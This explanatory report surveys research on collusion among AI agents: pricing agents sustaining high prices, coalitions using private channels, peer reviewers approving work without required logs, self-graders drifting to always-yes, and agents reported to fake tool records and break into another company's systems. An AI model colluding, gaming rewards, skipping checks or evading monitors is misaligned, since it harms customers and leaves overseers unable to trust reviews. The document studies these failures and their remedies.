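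But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price, its rival usually reacted in the same way, by cutting its own price and then returning to the old one. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same pattern from all 225 possible situations. Calvano and colleagues also found this in 92 percent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the sellers reliably resumed cooperation after a punishment. It could equally mean that prices return to the pattern after any disturbance, and that the sellers have no rule for punishing cuts.

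Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best plan a seller could follow against its partner's fixed strategy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behavior loses money, but a seller can also plan around its partner's reaction. The best plan raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. Calvano and colleagues had found that both sellers responded optimally in about half of their sessions, at least in the situations that arose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier check considered only one-step changes. They also trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, and the best plan still raised profit by 10.4 percent. This suggests that longer training narrows the gap but doesn't close it, though five pairs is a small sample.

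The high prices also depended on sellers facing the partner they had trained with. When the researchers matched sellers from different training runs and stopped their learning, prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had let their re-matched sellers keep learning, and Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

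Other critics doubt that the experiments are good evidence about real firms. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough did not collude at all, and it finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that sellers using neural networks charged high prices and responded to price cuts and increases much as the theory of punishment predicts. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can persist after Q-learners stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices don't require threats.

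The objection therefore weakens the explanation for the high prices more than the finding that they occur. Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers punish price cuts or have never tried a profitable one. But the explanation matters to anyone trying to lower prices, because a competitor that keeps experimenting could break up an arrangement that rests on untried options, yet might learn not to undercut sellers who reliably punish price cuts.

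### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used them as sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each seller was a separate agent instructed to maximize its own long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer. The sellers could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

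Small changes in the sellers' instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that long-term profit was what mattered, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level and led sellers to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced a seller's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The seller then set a substantially higher price. Reasoning about retaliation is therefore one cause of the high prices, whether or not a rival would actually have retaliated.

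In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion survives when sellers differ. They made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0 |
| Two patient models | 22 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7 |
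| One patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8 |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21 |
| Three patient models | 36 |
| Four patient models | 11 |
| Five patient models | 3 |

Most of these results agree with the folk theorem. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future punishment, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to punish. Differences between sellers generally help competition, but when the two models were of different sizes, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

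The two short-sighted sellers had individual objectives and did not collude, so the time span of an individual reward evidently matters a great deal. But a designer can't always choose a short span, because many useful jobs require an agent to give something up now for a later benefit.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that how a firm uses a model matters. Sellers that updated their prices only occasionally, using a summary of past results, moved toward the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. Sellers set up differently kept prices high in the same market. Language models that bid in auctions and can message one another sometimes collude openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the share of games with strong signs of illegal coordination, as scored by another model, ranged from 19 percent with Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent with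 Grok 4.

Fish et al. and Keppo et al. gave the models their objectives in words rather than training them on profit. Their results show how models respond to an individual goal, but not whether training on that goal would make collusion more common.

### Sellers that rely on the same model

In Fish and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 sellers reached high prices in about 100 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learners. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of one possible reason, that competing sellers may take advice from the same language model.

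Each of two sellers charges either a high or a low price. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive high prices are. With r = 1.5, the profits are:

| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges high | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 3.5 |
| Seller 1 charges low | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |

Whatever the other seller does, a seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, so this is a social dilemma between the sellers.

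In every round, the shared model leans toward high prices with probability θ and toward low prices otherwise. Each seller then receives a recommendation that matches this leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The sellers follow their recommendations. The chance that both charge the high price is

θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²

and the chance that seller 1 charges high while seller 2 charges low is ρ(1 − ρ). From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it if they earned less.

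When θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, both sellers charge high 41 percent of the time, both charge low 41 percent of the time, and they charge different prices 18 percent of the time. A seller earns 2.73 on average after a high recommendation and 2.27 after a low one, so retraining raises θ. With the same θ but a ρ of 0.6, the averages are 2.28 after a high recommendation and 2.72 after a low one, so retraining lowers θ.

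High recommendations are followed by high profits in the first case because the rival has usually received one too, although the high price itself still lowers the seller's profit by 0.5. Retraining compares what sellers earned after each recommendation, which differs from what one seller would gain by changing its price alone. If ρ is 1, the sellers always charge the same price, so the comparison is 3 against 2, as it would be with a team reward. The sellers have individual profits and never retaliate, but the shared model learns from their results as though they were one firm.

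Cao and Hu prove that high prices can last only if fidelity is above a threshold:

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r) / r)) / 2

With r = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices, while above it the outcome depends on the model's initial θ. With ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with θ below about 0.08 moves to low prices, and any other model moves to a θ of about 0.92. At that θ, about 84 percent of recommendations are for high prices, and the occasional low ones make the pattern harder to detect.

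Ordinary caution can push sellers above the threshold. Firms that want consistent advice reduce the randomness in a model's output, which raises ρ. Retraining rarely, on large batches of data, has a similar effect because a large batch averages out the random results that could tip the model back toward low prices if the batch were small.

The model assumes that sellers follow the recommendations and that the provider learns their prices and profits, so it describes a risk but doesn't estimate how common it is. In a revised version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) conclude that competition becomes more likely when anything loosens the link between the AI model's leaning and the prices charged, such as using different providers, adding noise to the recommendations, or following them less often. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized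 Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) likewise find in a theoretical model that customers are worse off when firms' predictions are more closely correlated. However, Keppo and colleagues' result with two models of different sizes suggests that models may need to differ in more than size.

### A coalition inside a team

A team reward that includes everyone affected would block the first route to collusion, as long as all the agents keep pursuing that reward. *Colosseum*, a framework by Nakamura and colleagues, tests what happens when some agents also have an aim of their own. Language-model agents share tasks such as transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software jobs or scheduling meetings, and they discuss their plans on a message board before acting.

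The agents in a coalition behave as if they were maximizing

(1 − λ) × team objective + λ × coalition objective

In the main experiments, the coalition objective is the sum of the coalition members' rewards. This is a team reward, but the team is too small because it leaves out the other agents, just as the sellers' joint profit leaves out the customers. The researchers set λ only loosely, by changing the wording of the instructions, and never trained the agents on this formula.

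Regret measures harm as the gap between the best joint reward and the one the team achieved. A second measure, the coalition advantage, compares the shortfalls of agents outside and inside the coalition. An agent's shortfall is the most it could have earned by changing only its own action, minus what it did earn. If agents outside the coalition each have a shortfall of 0.3 and those inside each have one of 0.1, the coalition advantage is 0.2. Another language model scores the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

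Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. In one condition, they gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. In the other, they also told the two agents to maximize their joint reward. They compared both conditions with teams that had only a public channel.

| Change from teams without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
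| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 point out of 5 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The researchers interpret the first column as hidden collusion, in which agents gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. That is possible, but the advantage rose in only 11 of 19 models, and chance alone would raise it in about half if the private channel had no effect. The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate. The evidence for collusion under instruction is much stronger.

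Even then, agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Across the 19 models, coalitions with more suspicious messages did not gain a larger advantage, and the correlation was slightly negative. Nakamura and colleagues call one form of this gap "collusion on paper", when agents plan to collude but then mostly choose ordinary actions. These agents may coordinate badly or lack the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. False claims about a colleague's availability spread further as more agents repeated them, but they distorted the team's beliefs more than they harmed its schedule.

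Someone who monitors only messages would therefore flag many plans that fail, and could miss agents that quietly gain an advantage. Monitoring only actions would miss the failed attempts. In further tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

A designer can remove the incentive for two agents to collude by making their rewards always add up to the same total. For example, if each seller's reward is its own profit minus its rival's, the two rewards add up to zero whatever prices they set, so the sellers cannot both gain by raising prices. With these rewards, sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market who were free to choose any price would settle at 1.25, well below the ordinary competitive price of 1.47.

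This protection applies only to two agents, because with three or more, two can still gain at the expense of a third. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* includes a purely competitive bluffing game for four players, in which the researchers offered language models a secret advantage to share with one partner and described it as unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models nearly always accepted. The other two refused, but often accepted the same advantage when it was described neutrally. Where the researchers let pairs play on with the advantage, the partners worked together against the other players and pulled ahead. Removing the instruction to maximize points made two of the models much less willing to accept, but most accepted as before. A competitive objective can therefore make models more willing to collude, but it is not the only reason they do.

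Two agents with constant-sum rewards can still collude to save effort. Suppose two agents write competing reports and split a reward of 1 according to whose report is better. Working hard subtracts 0.1 from an agent's payoff.

| | Agent 2 works hard | Agent 2 does little |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works hard | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Agent 1 does little | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The agents' rewards always add up to 1, but their payoffs after subtracting effort do not. Both are better off if both do little than if both work hard. If they meet only once, each does best to work hard whatever the other does. If they meet repeatedly and each threatens to work hard forever once the other does, both doing little is stable when δ is at least 2/3. This is the second route to collusion, with the designer in place of the customers. The designer could prevent it by not penalizing effort or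 by basing part of the reward on absolute quality.

Constant-sum rewards also discourage agents from helping each other. Suppose two agents split a reward of 1 in proportion to the quality of their reports. The reports have qualities of 6 and 4, so the agents receive 0.6 and 0.4. The first agent notices an error in the second's report, and pointing it out would raise that report's quality to 6. Total quality would rise from 10 to 12, but the first agent's reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so it earns more by keeping quiet.

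Giving each agent a bonus of slightly more than 0.05 per unit of total quality would make helping worthwhile, but the rewards would then no longer add up to a constant. If the designer judges quality by the agents' own assessments, both agents could gain by praising each other's reports without reading them.

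## Can agents check one another's work without colluding?

Language models that review each other's work tend to start approving it without the required evidence, even when their instructions forbid this. In the game where the problem is clearest, researchers almost eliminated the habit with a training method that never rewards an approval without that evidence, even if the work turns out to be correct.

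### The peer-verification game

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) introduced the game, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train agents. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. They then talk for five rounds, in messages of at most 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer.

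An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, which records every tool the partner used and what it returned. Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the agents have to reject.

After the verdicts, both agents receive a team reward of 10 points each for every verdict that correctly judged the partner's answer, so each gets 0, 10 or 20. The scoring does not take into account whether the reviewer had the log. The agents also learn which verdicts were right. Each then writes itself a private note, and both remember everything from earlier episodes.

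Across ten models, agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of interactions, though not in the first episode. A typical agent rejected its partner's work twice and learned each time that the partner had been right. By the fourth episode, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work.

Such notes are a good predictor of what an agent does next. In the published interactions of one model, Qwen3.6, Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents had written a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting the next time in 63.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 97.2 and 0 percent. This doesn't prove that the notes cause the acceptances, because the notes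 may partly express a decision the model was going to make anyway.

An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log, whether or not they made a deal. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which uses a shorter version of the game, describes some pairs that openly agreed to accept each other's work and others in which an agent relaxed the rule privately. In a small side experiment, an auditor asked agents whether the log had arrived. A false "yes" would have saved the partner 10 points, but none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was false. These agents seem to have shared a shortcut without being inclined to protect each other.

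The shortcut still harms anyone who relies on the reviews. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the untrained agents accepted 21 of the 26 wrong answers they reviewed without a log.

### Why following the rule doesn't pay

Suppose an agent has no log and its partner is right with probability p. Accepting earns an average of 10p points from that verdict and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting pays whenever p is above 1/2. In these tasks p is about 0.87, which gives the following average joint scores:

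| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| Alice rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

Alice raises the score by 7.4 points when she accepts, whatever Bob does. The agents therefore don't face a social dilemma, and unlike patient sellers, they don't need threats or trust to keep the arrangement going. All the harm falls on the person who wanted the work checked.

Accepting would still gain Alice 7.4 points if it earned 10 points only for its own correct verdicts, so the incentive doesn't come from sharing the reward either. The joint score gives Alice a reason to persuade Bob to accept, because Alice also earns points when Bob's verdict is right.

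An obvious remedy is to penalize agents for accepting wrong answers. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting a wrong answer. Accepting without evidence then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

If the partner is right 87 percent of the time (p = 0.87), the penalty must be at least 1.48/0.13, or about 11. It must be at least 36 if the partner is right 95 percent of the time, and 196 at 99 percent. The problem gets worse as agents become more competent, because a reviewer that accepts everything rarely accepts a wrong answer. The errors that a check is meant to catch are then too rare to have much effect on an average score.

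A very large penalty would let a few unlucky acceptances dominate the training signal. The right size also changes as the agents improve and differs between tasks.

The argument about competence is mathematical, and the evidence from existing models fits it only loosely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, the ten models solved between 82.0 and 91.5 percent of their own tasks and colluded in 14 to 85 percent of episodes. The two rates have a correlation of about 0.46, which is weak evidence with so few models. Gemma 4 31B colluded least, although it solved more tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which colluded most. Models evidently differ both in how strong their incentive is and in how readily they follow it.

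### Removing the incentive afterward

Changing the agents' score may not stop them from accepting without the log once this has become a habit. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, saved their histories, and continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
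|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, right or wrong, so such an acceptance now earned 10p − 10 points on average, less than a rejection for any p below 1. Even so, most pairs kept accepting over the four episodes of the test. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, and the agents' memory then sustained it.

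Replacing one of the agents didn't reliably end the collusion. With the reward switched off, the newcomers always rejected, but the remaining agents still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still on, half of the GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new.

Letting the agents send complete logs worked much better. When Cahyono then gave them deliberately faulty work to review, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty answers, so they could still review properly once it was possible to follow the rule. However, all these pairs had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

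### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the game. In their method, PROVE, the agents see the same joint score and the same feedback as before, including the message that a rule-abiding rejection was wrong. But the training algorithm ignores that score when it adjusts the network's weights. It uses a separate reward for each verdict, which the agents never see:

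| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, answer correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, answer wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log earns more by rejecting than by accepting, however often its partner is right, so there is no penalty to tune. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy when logs can be sent.

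The table mostly rewards agents for making sure the log arrives, and does less to encourage careful reading. With p = 0.87, an agent that accepts every answer that comes with a log, without reading the log, earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, while a perfect reviewer earns 1.

A ten-episode interaction involves hundreds of steps, so the method also has to work out which of them deserve credit. PROVE gives each step the reward for the result it most directly affects:

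| Step | Reward in training |
|---|---|
| Giving a verdict | The agent's own reward from the table above |
| Sending a message | The average of both agents' verdict rewards |
| Writing a private note | The reward for the agent's next verdict |
| Working on its own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

Most of these rewards are individual. Agents earn a team reward only for messages, because an agent can use a message to give its partner evidence as well as to ask for evidence in return.

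PROVE then uses GRPO, but compares single steps instead of whole interactions. Suppose an agent plays the same sequence of tasks four times and accepts without the log once in the first attempt and three times in each of the others. At −1 per unsupported acceptance, the attempts total −1, −3, −3 and −3, for an average of −2.5. If every step were scored by how far its attempt's total is from that average, all the steps of the first attempt would get +1.5, including the unsupported acceptance. PROVE instead compares that acceptance with the verdicts at the same point in the other attempts. If two of those are also unsupported acceptances and one is a rejection, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, for an average of −0.75. Each acceptance then scores −0.25 and the rejection +0.75, before the usual rescaling.

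### What the training achieved

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. Some interactions used short messages, and others allowed sending the log. They then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| Percentage of episodes, verdicts or tasks | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Log can't be sent: both agents accept | 65.0 | 1.0 |
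| Log can't be sent: an agent accepts | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Log can be sent: an agent accepts without it | 47.5 | 33.0 |
| Log can be sent: an agent that has it accepts | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Agents solve their own task | 87.0 | 86.5 |

Collusion fell from 97.5 percent of episodes before the six episodes of training to 2.5 percent of episodes afterward. The drop is far too large to be chance, and it lasted beyond the training itself. Task success did not change detectably, but the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss remains possible.

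Giving agents credit for their own tasks seems to have protected their ability to solve them. After four of the twelve training rounds, a version without that credit solved 80.8 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.7 percent for the full method, and it also colluded more.

The agents had not simply memorized the wording of the rule or the length of the messages. In tests of six episodes, collusion fell from 51.7 percent to zero with the rule rephrased, from 40.0 percent to zero with messages of up to 100 characters, and from 51.7 to 1.7 percent with messages of up to 400 characters.

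When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent still accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts. The partner did so in 69.0 percent, about as often as before. One trained agent is therefore enough to prevent most joint approvals, but it doesn't improve its partner's reviews.

The trained agents rejected more often than the untrained ones, so they learned more often that a rejection without the log had been wrong (164 times over the ten sequences, compared with 50). After such feedback, the untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78 percent of cases, and accepted in the next episode after 72 percent of those notes. The trained agents wrote such a note in only 32 percent of cases, and accepted in the next episode after 9 percent of them.

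The benefit to the person relying on the reviews is harder to judge. Across all the tests, the share of wrong answers that the agents rejected rose from 25.0 to 70.4 percent after training. But when the log can't be sent, trained agents reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, so those rejections don't show that they can identify wrong answers. When the log can be sent, the published percentages imply that untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 wrong answers and trained agents accepted 15 of 28. About half of those 15 acceptances came after the agent had received the complete log. Training taught agents to insist on evidence but did much less to improve how they used it, as one would expect when an agent can earn most of the reward without reading the evidence carefully.

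PROVE also needs evidence that a program can check. Its program cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters and checks whether at least 99 percent of them appear exactly in the partner's messages. This check missed some complete logs whose formatting differed slightly. Where logs could be sent, over a third of the trained agents' acceptances that it counted as unsupported had followed such a log. Similar checks could work for rules such as approving code only after it passes its tests, but not where deciding whether the evidence is good enough takes judgment.

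The evidence must also come from a source the agents can't alter. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident faked tool calls in their own records, and suggest cryptographically signed tool outputs as a safeguard. They trained and tested PROVE in only one kind of game, so nobody yet knows whether an agent trained on one checking rule would follow a very different one.

### A model that grades itself

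A developer can also have one model both produce and grade the answers. This is cheap, and it is attractive for tasks without an answer key. But when the same weights do both jobs, training can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient instead of improving the answers.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". The model writes a response, then answers yes or no to a question about each requirement. Its reward is based on the share of yes answers. If the response meets two of the three requirements, an honest grader gives it 2/3. The model can get a full reward by fixing the response or by answering yes to the third question anyway.

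The model's score on IFEval, a program-graded test of instruction-following, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent after 400 steps of this training. Dash and colleagues call the failure "always-yes collapse". They blame the shared weights and the fact that a grader is most likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write itself.

The researchers then added several safeguards. They also trained the model as a grader on examples with known answers and on its own recent responses, had it grade each requirement several times, and penalized it for yes votes on responses that had failed overall. With all of these safeguards, the model reached 77.0 percent on IFEval, a little above its starting point. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would still work after 400. Training with a separate, larger grader reached 84 to 85 percent after 500 steps.

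In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Test cases determined whether each program worked, so the grader could not make up its own reward. They still describe two ways the roles can "collude". In one, the "empty solution loop", the generator drifts toward blank or obviously wrong programs, which the grader can easily and correctly mark as wrong. The researchers prevented this by training the grader only on pairs that included at least one working program.

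The generator earns nothing for a blank program, so any such drift presumably comes through the weights it shares with the grader. Singh and colleagues don't report how large the drift was, so this is weaker evidence than the fall that Dash and colleagues measured.

In the other failure, the grader gives every program a score near the middle of the scale. Singh and colleagues stopped this by rewarding the grader only when its score was within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that threshold, a score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5. A grader that is 60 percent sure a program works would earn 0.6 on average by giving it a 1, so 0.5 is not the best score for a grader that can judge programs better than chance. The grader may still favor 0.5 early in training, when it can barely judge them.

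With both safeguards, the jointly trained model's first attempts solved up to 8.7 percentage points more problems than those of a model trained only to write programs.

### Would a different grader help?

Giving the grader separate weights does not fully solve the problem. Zhang lists "verifier–policy collusion" among the field's open problems, because a grader from the same family as the model it grades can drift along with it until its judgments are no longer informative. Zhang found only one remedy in the literature, using graders from different families, and calls it brittle.

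*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a good reason for that caution. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems with no room to write out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterward. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the model learned to give wrong answers that all three accepted.

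The grader accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem and write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. It accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9 percent when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. It could solve 93 percent of these problems, but the proposed answer had been swaying it. The method fails if the grader can't solve the problem, and in a programming test it made the smallest grader worse.

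A self-grader can inflate its pass rate only by accepting wrong answers, so its pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The pass rate can therefore be inflated more when the model is weak. In the peer-verification game, by contrast, agents have the greatest incentive to skip the check when they are strong.

### One reward for the team, or one for each role?

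Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *MarsRL* how a team reward can teach a verifier to report errors that don't exist. Their team has a solver, a verifier that looks for errors and a corrector that fixes them. Suppose the solver is right, the verifier wrongly reports an error, and the corrector still gives the right answer. A reward for the final answer reinforces the false report.

They therefore gave each role its own reward. The solver and the corrector earned rewards for correct answers, and the verifier for correctly judging whether an answer was right. Before training, the team scored 85.6 percent on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, slightly below the 86.5 percent its solver scored alone. After training, the team scored 93.3 percent and its solver alone scored 91.1 percent.

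The solver, verifier and corrector shared one network, which helped here. When Liu and colleagues trained only the verifier and the corrector, the solver improved to 90.4 percent, slightly more than when they trained only the solver. Sharing weights between a worker and its reviewer is evidently not harmful in itself. Liu and colleagues had an answer key, so the verifier could not increase its reward by becoming lenient.

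They didn't train the same team with a single shared reward, so their results can't show how much the separate rewards contributed. Luo and colleagues didn't make this comparison either. They argue mathematically that training on the joint score would reinforce collusion, but they didn't run that training.

A fair test would keep PROVE's reward table and change only who receives the rewards. In one version, each agent would get the reward for its own verdict at every step of reviewing, and in the other, both agents would get the sum of the two rewards. Accepting without the log would lower an agent's reward in either version. But with individual rewards, Alice would have no reason to send Bob its log, because it would help only Bob's verdict. With the sum, Alice would have a reason to send it, but its reward would also vary with Bob's mistakes, so it would probably learn more slowly.

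## What have large groups of AI agents done in practice?

Groups of AI agents have divided up work, all made the same mistake at once, fixed prices and sabotaged one another. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into another company's computers. We can't tell from these cases whether team or individual rewards caused the behavior, because nobody trained the same agents under both. Most of the agents got their aims from written instructions, and little is public about the rewards they had received in training.

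### Working together on software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with its Claude models. In one, 45 agents received the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic pointed independent agents at particular sections of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the results were:

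| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used (millions) | 27 | 6.5 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

About half of the flaws the group found were outside the main directories where the independent agents had to search. Within them, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from choosing where to search, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

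The agents in the group built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, although they were copies of one model with one prompt. They had a reason to specialize, because only new flaws counted and a second agent that found the same flaw added nothing. Amir and colleagues predict that groups benefit from differences between agents in similar tasks. The forum also let agents see what others had tried. But Anthropic reports only the group's total, so some of the 45 agents may have contributed very little.

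Coordination was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. Some groups had instructions only to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. How the groups were organized hardly mattered, and all the games were bad.

The models differed in how their agents worked together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files, so a low rate of conflict can mean that agents are avoiding one another. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted.

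### Many copies with the same idea

When 30 agents started an early version of the game project at the same moment, 18 of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

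Like the flaw hunters, these agents could communicate, yet many still chose the same projects. One possible reason is that each had to produce something impressive of its own, so it lost nothing by duplicating another agent's project.

Similar choices do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

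Anthropic treats this as a failure caused by conformity, but it may also be a social dilemma. If asking more often gets an agent served sooner, each agent gains by doing so, even though they all lose when the system is overloaded. In that case, agents running different models might also have overloaded it. Mixing models, or telling the agents to maximize total jobs completed, would help separate the two causes. Anthropic doesn't report either test.

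### Prices, queues and unpopular jobs

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximize its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up charging the same. A better test is how far the price is above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report for this condition.

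*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more controlled tests with smaller groups. In its pricing game, three sellers with a cost of 10 competed for ten rounds and could send one another messages. The cheapest seller won each sale. Every seller's goal was its own total profit, and only the wording of the prompts changed. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed high.

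| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Goal and rules only | 1 of 5 |
| Advice to value long-term returns added | 0 of 5 |
| Same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Collusion was evidently possible under an individual goal, but not certain. The effect of the persona is unclear, because a gap as large as the one between 0 and 3 runs would arise by chance about one time in six even if the persona made no difference.

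In another test, three agents each had to run a 6-hour job and then a 4-hour job on one shared processor, which was cheap for only the first 20 hours. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, agent A used this power, always to move C ahead of B, who was next in line. C often did the same for A. Together, A and C could then finish all their jobs in the 20 cheap hours, leaving B unable to afford any of its own. Charging $80 for each use of the power weakened the alliance.

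This harmed B but didn't waste the processor. If everyone had kept their original turns, the three 6-hour jobs would have filled 18 hours, and no agent could have afforded its second job at the higher price. With the alliance, the processor finished four jobs instead of three, all for two agents.

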